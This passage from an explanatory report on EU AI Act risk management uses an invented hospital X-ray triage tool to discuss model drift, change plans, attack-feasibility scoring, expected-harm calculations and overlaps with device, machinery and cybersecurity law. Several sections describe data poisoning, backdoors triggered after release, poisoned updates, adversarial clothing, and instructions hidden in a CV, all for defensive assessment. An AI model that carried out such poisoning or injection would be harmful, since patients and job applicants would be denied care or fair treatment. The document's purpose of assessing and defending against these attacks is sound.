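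If it is not, the provider could lower the score at which the tool flags an image. This takes effect quickly and is easy to undo, but increases false alarms. The provider could also exclude portable scanners until the model can read their images, or retrain the model. New images without diagnoses may not be enough for retraining. In the sepsis study, researchers added 1,500 unlabelled patient records from 2017–2019 to training data from 2008–2016 and used a method for adapting to new data. The resulting model missed about as many cases as one trained on the 2008–2016 records alone.

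### When an update needs a new assessment

Repairing a high-risk system after release can mean that it needs a new conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements that it had to pass before release. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the intended purpose.

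Drift is not a change to the AI system, so it never triggers a new assessment, but retraining the model to restore its performance might. A provider may therefore be tempted to postpone retraining, even though letting the model decay breaches the duty of consistent performance in Article 15.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes several borderline cases in recruitment software. In one, an employer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. In another, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings. In a third, a vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. CERRE does not classify these cases and asks for guidance with criteria and examples. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines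 on the subject.

Retraining a model on fresh data of the same kind can change how it treats people. When Vela and colleagues retrained a model of hospital waiting times at different dates, the patients' age and gender sometimes raised the prediction, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. Because even routine retraining may affect compliance, a provider has to compare the old and new versions on each relevant group.

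The European Commission's *Recital 128* points to a low threshold for a substantial modification, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. CERRE takes a more practical test from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules. Under that test, a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The Blue Guide also says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect, which reduces the work involved in a new assessment.

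#### Changes fixed in advance

A provider can avoid many new assessments by planning its updates from the start. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The 2026 amendment rewrote paragraph 3 of the article but did not change this rule.

The rule does not clearly cover the X-ray tool, because its model stays fixed between releases. But the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) leads to the same result, since it excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. CERRE also thinks that updating a hospital system under a change plan declared in advance would probably not be a substantial modification.

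For the X-ray tool, such a plan might allow the provider to retrain the model twice a year on new images from the same hospitals, without changing its design or purpose. The provider could release the new version only if it flagged at least 95% of 1,000 sealed images of collapsed lungs, and at least 90% for each type of scanner. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images but more than 4 points with 100 images from portable scanners, so the 90% requirement gives weaker protection for those scanners unless the provider collects more images from them. The plan should also specify how to return to the previous version.

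The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Congress let the FDA approve "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI two years later. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

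The American plans are more specific than anything in the AI Act, which says little about what a planned change must look like. An outside reviewer also always examines them. Under Article 43(2), by contrast, providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses, including recruitment. Such a provider decides alone how much future change its first assessment covers, and has an incentive to draft the plan broadly.

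Even a well-designed plan covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient afterwards. The first provider recalibrates its model under an approved plan, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores on a different scale from the ones its provider tested it with, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. Article 72 requires monitoring to include interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but the second provider can monitor this interaction only if somebody tells it about the first provider's update.

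## How can accidents, drift and attacks be judged on one scale of risk?

The provider of the X-ray tool has now recorded several risks and has limited money to address them. It can count the collapsed lungs that the tool misses in ordinary use and monitor whether that number grows. It has no such count for an attack that has never happened, yet the AI Act defines every risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the provider has to judge whether all the remaining risks together are acceptable.

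### Why past frequency is a poor guide to attacks

Suppose ten comparable X-ray tools have each been in use for five years, and nobody has reported a poisoned model in any of them. If poisoning were a type of accident, the provider could use this record to estimate an upper limit on its probability. If the yearly probability per tool were above 5.8%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 50 years of combined use without an incident, so the provider could be fairly confident that the true figure is lower.

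That calculation is reliable only if next year resembles the last 50, but a single published method can suddenly make an attack much easier. It also depends on somebody having noticed any poisoned model, which is doubtful for a backdoor. The probability of an attack can also rise with sales, because a tool used in 500 hospitals is a more attractive target than one used in five.

Attackers, unlike drift, also respond to defences. If the provider starts signing image files, an intruder may instead target the server that distributes updates.

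Finally, an attack can affect every copy of the tool at once. A poisoned update can reach all 20 hospitals on the same day, whereas a new scanner affects only one. If a backdoor suppressed half of the correct alerts for 90 days at one hospital, the tool would miss about 12 more patients, of whom 0.6 on average would be seriously harmed. Across all 20 hospitals, it would miss 234 more patients, of whom 11.7 on average would be seriously harmed.

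### Scoring how hard an attack is

When security engineers don't know how often an attack will happen, they often judge how difficult it is instead. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for cars, uses this approach in its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Analysts rate each attack's feasibility on four levels and combine that rating with the attack's impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

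An annex to the standard gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. One adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. The table applies this method, using invented scores, to an intruder who alters X-rays on a hospital's network.

| Factor | Range of points | First attacker | Later attacker with published code |
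|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0 to 19 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 to 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 to 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 30 | 11 |
| Feasibility | | Very low | High |

The rating goes from one end of the scale to the other although nobody has changed the tool.

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, found the same instability when they applied the three methods to attacks on cars that require physical access to a component. Two methods always rated such attacks as very low, however poorly the component was protected. The points method could give the same attack any of the four ratings, depending on who the attackers were and how much they already knew. For an attack with major impact, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4. Breier and Hou also cite criticism from within the car industry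 that the points method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts disagree about what counts as a window of opportunity.

Smart-card evaluators partly solve this problem by rating the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. For AI models, the effort of repeating an attack is usually the safer basis for a decision, because researchers regularly publish new attacks.

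Test results can make the scores less dependent on opinion. *FRAME* (2025) scores each attack on an AI system using its feasibility, impact and measured success rate. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses the same set of indicators to measure a model's errors on manipulated inputs and on accidentally corrupted ones. Neither method replaces an estimate of how often somebody will attack.

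The attacker's effort is also hard to express as one number. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, poisoned half of the training data of a road-sign classifier, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. They recorded the effort as 21 steps, about 17 minutes of computing and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, but found no consistent way to combine the three. Few real attackers could poison half of the training data, and the 17 minutes do not include the time needed to get access to it.

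To estimate the probability of an attack, the provider has to consider motive as well as feasibility, because an easy attack may interest nobody. Suppose 200 groups are capable of the attack, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying it on this tool in a given year, and 30% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 200 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.06 a year. If published code raises the number of capable groups to 2,000, the expected number rises to 0.6, which means about a 45% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. Testers can measure the 30%, but the other two inputs are guesses. Writing them down separately at least lets a reviewer challenge each one.

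### Analysing safety and security together

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies a safety method from ISO 26262 and a security method, TARA (threat analysis and risk assessment), to the same neural networks, which interpret camera images for self-driving cars. The safety method rates how severe a harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether the driver could still prevent it.

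The two methods gave different priorities. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, mattered relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker could exploit them without triggering the car's usual safety responses. Sensitivity to small changes in the image was important under both methods.

Pavlitska and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data, so the study cannot settle which ranking is right. One rating also shows how easily reasoning about accidents enters a security analysis. They rated an attack that uses an object unknown to the model as only moderately feasible because such inputs are rare. Rarity makes it less likely that a car will meet the object by chance, but an attacker can put it on the road deliberately.

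A provider can also analyse both kinds of cause in one procedure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) compares several established techniques for this purpose. It finds failure mode and effects analysis less suited to risks that arise from how components interact. HAZOP, which examines deviations from a process's intended design, assumes a clear design intent and no adversary. The paper turns instead to methods that include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which models who or what controls each part of a system and identifies how that control could become unsafe.

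STPA-Sec is the version of STPA for security. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, describe it in five steps, which might look like this for the X-ray tool:

1. **Losses.** A patient dies or suffers injury because treatment came too late.
2. **Hazards.** An image of a collapsed lung waits in the ordinary queue.
3. **Control actions.** The tool moves an image forward, a radiologist opens the next image, and the provider installs a new model.
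4. **Unsafe circumstances.** The tool leaves an urgent image where it is, or the provider installs a model that somebody has tampered with.
5. **Constraints.** No image may wait unread for more than an hour, whatever the model's result, and hospitals may run only models whose hash the provider has confirmed.

The one-hour constraint limits the delay whatever its cause, so the analyst can see that the constraint is useful without knowing which cause is most likely.

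Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to automate part of this work and tested it on five AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool looks for ways an attacker could feed false data to a device in use, including through connected equipment from other manufacturers. A language model graded the tool's attack scenarios as 95.3% accurate on average. Of the known vulnerabilities the tool retrieved, 63.2% were relevant, so an analyst would have to discard the rest. Neither figure measures how many real vulnerabilities the tool missed.

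STPA-Sec identifies scenarios but doesn't assign them probabilities. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 survey, reports that many studies combine STPA with other techniques, including fault tree analysis. A fault tree can include probabilities, but the probabilities of attacks would still have to be guessed.

### Assuming that the attack succeeds

A provider can avoid those guesses by assuming that the attack happens and judging only the consequences, as the guidance on ISO 14971 allows. This is useful because it directs attention to attacks that reach every hospital at once. But it works badly as the sole criterion. Almost any tampering with the X-ray tool could kill somebody, so the provider could not tell which attack to deal with first. A file without probabilities also fits poorly with the Act's definition of risk.

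Breier and Hou propose a more limited assumption for car hardware. An analyst assumes that a component cannot resist an attack until the required evidence exists. For the X-ray tool, the provider would assume that every attempted attack succeeds until testers had measured the actual success rate, but would still estimate how often attempts occur.

They also compare different routes to the same harm, because an easy route can make a difficult one irrelevant. Of ten published attacks on car components that they reviewed, seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and four attacked a cryptographic calculation. An intruder who has the password to a hospital's queue software can delay a patient without causing the model to make an error. Until the provider closes that route, making the model more resistant to altered images will do little to protect patients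 from delays.

### The X-ray tool's risks in harms per year

The provider can put accidents, drift and attacks on one scale by expressing each as an expected number of serious harms a year. As before, the hospitals see 2,000 collapsed lungs a year, and 5% of patients whose collapsed lung is missed come to serious harm.

| Cause | Extra missed patients | Serious harms if it happens |
|---|---|---|
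| Ordinary errors, 95% sensitivity | 100 | 5 |
| Drift to 85% at all hospitals for a year | 200 | 10 |
| Backdoor that suppresses half of correct alerts at all hospitals for 90 days | 234 | 11.7 |

The last row starts from the tool's 1,900 correct alerts a year. Over 90 days, the tool would normally raise about 468 of these (1,900 × 90/365), but the backdoor suppresses 234 of them. Such a large loss would show up in testing, so the trigger must be something that appears only after release, such as a mark that many scanners begin to add.

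Of the three causes, only ordinary errors are certain to occur. If *p* is the yearly probability of the attack, its expected harm is 11.7*p*. This equals the 5 harms from ordinary errors when *p* is about 0.43 (5/11.7), or roughly one attack every two years and four months. A provider that thinks attacks are much rarer than that can conclude that ordinary errors are the larger risk, without deciding whether the probability is 1% or 10%.

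With this break-even calculation, the provider only has to judge whether an attack is more or less likely than a particular value, which is easier than estimating how likely it is. A range can also help. If the provider's experts put *p* anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5, the expected harm lies between 0.01 and 2.3 a year. The provider needs a better estimate only if the right decision changes within that range.

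Expected values don't show how harm is spread over time. At *p* = 0.1, the attack causes an average of 1.2 serious harms a year, but there are none in most years and about 12 within three months in the year it happens. A provider may reasonably set a second limit on the harm that any single event can cause.

### Which measures are worth taking at low probabilities?

To compare measures, the provider also needs a probability for drift. The table uses an assumed 30% chance each year that sensitivity falls to 85% everywhere for the whole year, which adds 3 expected harms. It shows how many serious harms a year each measure would prevent on its own, based on invented figures for the measures' effects.

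| Measure | Assumed effect | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for images that wait over an hour | 2% of missed patients come to serious harm instead of 5% | 4.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Pooled monitoring and a quick return to the old model or queue | Drift lasts 30 days instead of a year, an attack 15 days instead of 90 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Training the image model in-house on data of known origin | The attack becomes 80% less likely | 0.09 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

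The alarm is worthwhile even if nobody attacks the tool, because it also limits the harm from ordinary errors and drift. When attacks are unlikely, monitoring is worthwhile mainly because of drift. Whether in-house training is worthwhile depends entirely on the attack probability *p*, and the 80% figure may be optimistic, since an attacker who cannot poison the model may find another route.

The provider will accept at most 6 serious harms a year. Ordinary errors and drift add up to 8, so in-house training alone could never meet that limit. Monitoring alone would meet it if *p* stayed below 39%, and the alarm alone would if *p* stayed below 60%. With both in place, the expected total would be 2.9 even if the attack were certain to happen every year. Because the two measures limit the damage, the provider's decision hardly depends on *p*, which it cannot estimate.

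This result depends on the alarm and the monitoring still working during an attack. An intruder who controls the queue software might silence the alarm, and a hospital might mute it because it sounds too often. The provider therefore has to test the measures together and look for a single weakness that could disable both.

The benefits also overlap. Once the alarm and monitoring are in place, in-house training prevents only about 0.06 serious harms a year at *p* = 10%, compared with 0.9 without them. If the provider adds up the reductions in the table, it will overestimate the measures' combined effect.

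### From a cybersecurity risk to an Article 9 risk

Clause 9 of prEN 18282, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, covers which cybersecurity risks are relevant, whether to accept them, and how they relate to the AI system's risk control measures. CEN-CENELEC intend the results to feed into the AI system's overall risk management process, which prEN 18228 describes.

The two drafts treat risk to organisations differently. A note in prEN 18282 associates cybersecurity risk with harm to an organisation, whereas prEN 18228 is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to the iTeh Standards preview. Read literally, prEN 18282 would pass on results that prEN 18228 excludes.

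The difference could change which risks come first. If a competitor steals the X-ray model, the provider may lose millions without any patient being harmed. An intruder who hides one patient's collapsed lung may cost the provider little, but the patient may die. An analyst who scored both by their cost to the company would rank the theft first, whereas Article 9 requires ranking the danger to the patient first.

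The drafts also measure probability at different points. In prEN 18282, a cybersecurity risk combines the size of a loss or disruption with the probability of the incident. The Act's definition of risk, which that draft also reproduces, uses the probability of the harm. If an intruder has a 10% chance of altering an image and one such alteration in 20 leads to serious injury, the probability of the incident is 10% and the probability of the harm is 0.5%. Copying the 10% into the Article 9 file would overstate the risk twentyfold.

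The mismatch looks more like a drafting problem than a disagreement. The note derives from a general information security standard, and the introduction to prEN 18282 states that attacks can harm health, safety and fundamental rights. Until the drafters resolve the mismatch, the provider can rescore each attack by its effect on people and keep business losses in a separate column.

### How much residual risk is acceptable?

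To decide how much security is enough, the provider needs a stricter criterion than whether hospitals have fewer serious harms with the tool than without it. They would have 100 a year without the tool and, even in a year with the backdoor attack, about 17 with it. The tool would therefore meet the weaker criterion without any protection against poisoning.

#### Who decides

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, and it also pays for any further measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this a serious objection to leaving the decision to companies, which have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They do not think standards bodies are a good substitute, because these consist largely of industry insiders, have little experience with human rights and make little room for civil society. They want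 regulators to guide the decision and affected groups to contribute to it.

The European Parliament had proposed involving experts and outside stakeholders, where relevant. The legislators left this out of Article 9 and put it in recital 65, which is not binding, along with a request that providers document and explain their choices. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, and guidance on providers' obligations is to come later.

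Patients and radiologists could help the provider of the X-ray tool decide whether 6 serious harms a year are too many. They can contribute much less to the estimate of *p*, and the provider may have good reason not to show them its list of unrepaired weaknesses. It could ask independent security specialists about *p* instead.

#### Whether cost counts

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that risk reduction has to stop somewhere and that providers should justify where they stop. They borrow four factors from the law of negligence: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what precautions cost, and how much those precautions reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, limiting all cars to five kilometres an hour would prevent accidents but make driving much less useful.

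They acknowledge that a strict rule that ignores cost would signal that regulators will not tolerate reckless companies, and would seem to avoid value judgements. But they reply that companies weigh costs anyway, and that forbidding this encourages them to hide their reasoning. To prevent abuse, they suggest the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company may refuse a measure only if the measure's burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Some practitioners demand a greater disproportion when the risk is greater.

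The difference is large in the X-ray example. If in-house training costs €300,000 a year and the provider would spend up to €1 million to prevent one serious harm, the training must prevent at least 0.3 harms a year to justify its cost. On its own, it does so if *p* is at least 3.2%. With the alarm and monitoring already in place, *p* would have to be at least 48%. If the provider treats only costs above ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, these thresholds fall to 0.32% and 4.8%. With the alarm and monitoring in place, a provider that believes *p* is about 5% would therefore reject the training under a simple comparison of costs and benefits but adopt it under this version of ALARP.

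The final Act uses neither formula, though its wording leaves room for considering cost. Teichmann proposes adjusting the requirements to the uncertainty of a risk as well as its severity. On that view, not knowing *p* is a reason for more caution, so a provider should not simply pick the lowest value in the range for *p*.

#### Immature defences and the state of the art

The draft prEN 18228 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, defined as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time. A note equates this with generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research.

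Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticise a very similar definition from the Commission as almost circular. The definition leaves unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. If the practice of large companies determines the state of the art, commercial pressure can lower it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepts in AI, which they attribute to competition with OpenAI.

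The definition is hard to apply to attacks on models. No scanner reliably finds backdoors, so the state of the art may not require a provider to scan for them. But other suitable measures are well established, including file hashes, saved copies of earlier models and alarms outside the model. A provider should look for good practice across the whole system before concluding that none exists.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a system can remain too dangerous even after its provider has reduced the risks as far as the state of the art allows. Under Article 9, immature defences are therefore a reason to limit what the system does. For example, if hospitals used the tool to rule out collapsed lungs without a radiologist, and no known technique could show that it had no backdoor, the provider might have to withdraw that use.

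#### Whether interference with rights can be scored

Counting harms works for the X-ray tool because every harm in the tables is a serious injury or death from late treatment. The Act also covers fundamental rights, which have no such common unit. Prinzie observes in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a standards forum, that many methods define acceptable risks to health and safety, but methods for fundamental rights are lacking. Prinzie gives the example of a student whom an AI system wrongly refuses a place on a course, an infringement that the system's benefits to others typically cannot make up for. The only reply recommends ethical assessments, transparency and consulting the people affected, but gives no method for setting a limit.

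The law allows some weighing of qualified rights, such as privacy, but legislators and courts do that weighing. It does not follow that a company may trade one person's rights for its customers' convenience.

Part of the assessment can still be numerical. A provider can estimate how many qualified applicants a recruitment tool wrongly rejects, whether the rate differs between groups, and how much an attack would increase it. It can also compare two measures against the same interference. But it cannot calculate how many wrongful rejections equal one injury. A sensible procedure is to check first whether an interference is lawful, then rank risks separately for each right and for health, without adding them together.

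Even then, reducing one risk can increase another. Pooled monitoring would prevent about 3 serious harms a year if there were hardly any attacks, but it requires 20 hospitals to send confirmed diagnoses to one company, which creates a new target for anyone who wants medical records. The provider can reduce this risk by having each hospital count its own misses and send only the totals, although this makes it harder to investigate why performance has declined.

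## How do the rules for medical devices, machinery and cybersecurity fit with the AI Act?

The invented X-ray tool needs a risk file even without the AI Act, because it is also a medical device. Several EU product laws can apply to the same product, and a company may sell it only once it complies with all of them. Which laws apply differs a great deal between products:

| Invented product | Product-specific law | Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
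|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray sorting tool | Medical Device Regulation | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Does not apply |
| Recruitment software that employers install | None | Apply directly from 2 December 2027 | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| Camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes close | Machinery Regulation | Do not apply directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | Applies from 11 December 2027 |

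The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products that connect to a device or network.

### One risk process for several laws

Two provisions of the AI Act let a provider avoid running a separate process for each law. Article 8(2) covers products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Their providers may build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures they already have. Article 9(10) covers only risk management but is not limited to Section A. It lets any provider that another EU law requires to manage risks internally combine that process with the one in Article 9.

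Neither provision removes a requirement. The consultancy site OpenRegulatory writes in *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) that medical device manufacturers can integrate the two sets of controls "provided both sets of requirements remain fully covered". A provider could therefore keep one list of hazards for the X-ray tool, but would have to add the hazards that only the AI Act covers.

Combining the processes also makes it easier to notice when a measure that reduces a risk under one law increases a risk under another. For example, the security team might make the tool log radiologists out after two minutes without activity. This hinders intruders, but at night it may delay the reading of an urgent image. A team that keeps safety and security in separate files could easily overlook the conflict.

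*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on applying Articles 8(2) and 9(10). The guidelines are to cover only the laws in Section A.

### Medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation already requires most of what Article 9 of the AI Act does. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a device's life, from identifying hazards to revising measures after sale, in a cycle much like that of ISO 14971.

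The medical device rules are clearer than the AI Act on misuse. Their duty to control risks expressly covers the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, whereas step (d) of Article 9(2) refers back only to the risks of intended use. The provider of the X-ray tool must therefore reduce the risk of hospitals treating unflagged images as clear, even if a court adopts the narrowest reading of Article 9.

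#### What the AI Act adds

In guidance numbered MDCG 2025-6, MDCG (2025), the coordination group of national authorities for medical devices, and the AI Act's own Artificial Intelligence Board explain how the laws apply together. The guidance is not binding. It starts from the view that the device regulations cover the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The main additions are:

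| Subject | Device regulations | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Health and safety | Also fundamental rights |
| Data | Reliable clinical data that represent the patients | Quality rules for training, validation and test data, including checks for bias |
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and other IT threats | Measures against AI-specific attacks such as data and model poisoning |
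| Records | Tracing each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the system operates |
| After release | Surveillance and incident reports | Also interaction with other AI systems, and monitoring by deployers |

MDCG also states, citing Article 9, that cybersecurity should be part of the risk management system. This supports the view that a provider has to assess the risks from attackers under Article 9, although the article never mentions attackers.

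Some of the AI Act's requirements can work against patient safety if a provider applies them mechanically. Human oversight normally reduces risk, and MDCG guidance treats it as a risk control measure. But MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow a person to intervene in critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. The provider has to decide in its risk assessment when to allow an override.

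The guidance also reduces duplication when a model changes after release. According to MDCG, planned changes that are exempt from a new assessment under Article 43(4) should not count as changes to the certified device under the device regulations either. Manufacturers can therefore use one change plan for both the AI Act and the device regulations, at least for systems that keep learning.

#### Devices that hospitals build themselves

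A medical device is high-risk under the AI Act's product route only if an outside body has to assess it. According to MDCG, this includes every device in Class IIa or above, which would cover the X-ray tool. MDCG excludes devices that a hospital makes and uses itself under the conditions of the device regulations.

Suppose a hospital trains its own model to sort X-rays, with the same 95% sensitivity. A missed collapsed lung is as dangerous there as anywhere else, but Articles 9 and 15 may not apply. The hospital may also have fewer people who can test for poisoning or drift than a company with many customers. Annex III separately lists systems for emergency patient triage, so a tool that sorts emergency patients might still be high-risk. MDCG acknowledges that in-house AI carries risks and promises more guidance on it.

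#### Where the guidance is out of date

MDCG 2025-6 dates from June 2025, so it gives the old starting date of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. It also interprets "placing on the market" as referring to each individual product, so a device sold after the starting date would have to comply even if the manufacturer had sold identical ones before. Recital 39 of the July 2026 amendment, however, extends the exemption for existing systems to later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer that relied only on MDCG 2025-6 would plan for the wrong date and might do compliance work on products that are exempt.

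#### Hazards from data and drift

ISO 14971 does not list the ways a trained model can go wrong. AAMI, a US association for medical technology, published the guide TIR34971 in 2023 to fill this gap. The guide keeps the steps of ISO 14971 and adds examples specific to machine learning, including incorrect or incomplete data, biased selection of patients, users who trust a system too much, and systems that change as they learn. ISO/TS 24971-2, a specification that ISO and IEC approved in June 2026, is the guide's international successor.

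For the X-ray tool, such examples lead to entries that a list of physical hazards would not suggest:

| Cause | Sequence of events | Hazardous situation |
|---|---|---|
| Few training images from portable scanners | The model learns little about such images and gives a collapsed lung a low score | An urgent image waits in the ordinary queue |
| A hospital buys new scanners after release | The images no longer resemble the training data, and sensitivity falls | The same, but more often over time |
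| Labellers copied an earlier tool's results | The model learns that tool's mistakes | The same, for the kinds of image that the earlier tool missed |

These lists help a team find causes, but the team still has to measure how often each cause leads to a miss. The guidance is part of a device safety standard, so a provider that follows it must still address fundamental rights separately.

### Machinery

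The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Two sections of its Annex III matter most for AI.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for a machine's safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software. These requirements cover an intruder who replaces the installed model in the robot arm's camera system. They are harder to apply to someone who poisoned the training images before the manufacturer built the machine, because the section covers the finished machine and its software.

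Section 1.2.1, on control systems, is broader. Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, a control system must withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. Wearing a patterned vest designed to make the camera system overlook the wearer is such an influence, even though it corrupts no software. The machinery rules therefore cover some adversarial examples, although they don't use that term.

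The same section has special rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve.

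The first of these rules is an example of a limit that does not depend on the model. A mechanical stop keeps the arm in its area whether the model is accurate, outdated or poisoned. But the rules on evolving behaviour, like the similar phrase in the draft of ISO 12100, do not clearly cover a fixed model that gets worse because its surroundings change, for instance when workers start wearing dark uniforms.

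#### What the 2026 amendment changed

Machinery used to be in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so Articles 9 and 15 would have applied to it directly. The European Union's July amendment moved it to Section B. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B, mainly the rule on classification in Article 6(1) and a new rule on real-world testing. The change affects AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, but a system that is high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III must still meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

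The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that supplement or amend a law under powers set by the legislators. The acts must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and of its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after release and incident reports. They must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

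The AI Act's requirements start to apply to other regulated products on the same date, so machinery loses no protection if the Commission is on time. If the Commission is late, the amendment has no fallback to apply Articles 9 and 15 to machinery in the meantime. The existing sections on corruption and control systems would still apply, but they contain nothing as detailed as Article 10 on training data or Article 72 on monitoring.

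Some protections may be lost even if the acts arrive on time. The Commission is not required to reflect Article 25, on information from suppliers, or Article 26, on monitoring and log-keeping by deployers. A manufacturer that buys the model for its robot arm would have to negotiate for information about the training data without being able to rely on Article 25(4). The factory might have no duty to report that the camera system has started to overlook people.

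It is also unclear whether the new requirements will cover fundamental rights. The amendment empowers the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. If the camera system recognised men more reliably than women, the resulting injuries would be a safety matter. If it also recorded how long each worker spent away from the machine, that intrusion on privacy might fall outside the new requirements, although data protection law would still apply.

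The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery manufacturers. But until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, they may rely on harmonised standards under the Act to show compliance.

### Does compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act cover attacks on models?

Under new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a provider need not prove separately that a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act. According to recital 19 of the amendment, the legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

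The X-ray tool's provider cannot use the shortcut, because the Cyber Resilience Act, as published on EUR-Lex, excludes medical devices. The provider therefore has to meet Article 15(5) directly, as well as the security requirements of the device rules. Article 42(3) is also of little use to machinery manufacturers, because Article 15 no longer applies to them directly. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can help them meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the machinery rules, but they have to demonstrate the overlap themselves.

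The shortcut matters more for software with an Annex III use, such as the recruitment software. But the Cyber Resilience Act covers software products and the remote processing they need to function, so it may not cover a service that employers use only through a website.

#### The three conditions

Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act sets three conditions. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, and the manufacturer's processes must meet the vulnerability-handling rules in Part II. The manufacturer must also demonstrate in its EU declaration of conformity that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

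Annex I never mentions training data, data poisoning or adversarial examples. Tested against five attacks on the recruitment software, its requirements fit some much better than others:

| Attack | Closest specific requirement | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters applications in the database | Protect the integrity of stored data | Well |
| An intruder replaces the model file | Protect the integrity of programs | Well |
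| A supplier's model contains a backdoor | List components and handle their vulnerabilities | Partly; a list does not reveal a backdoor |
| Somebody puts false records into the training data | None that clearly fits | Poorly; the annex concerns the product's own data |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV | None that clearly fits | Poorly; nobody has altered the file since the applicant submitted it |

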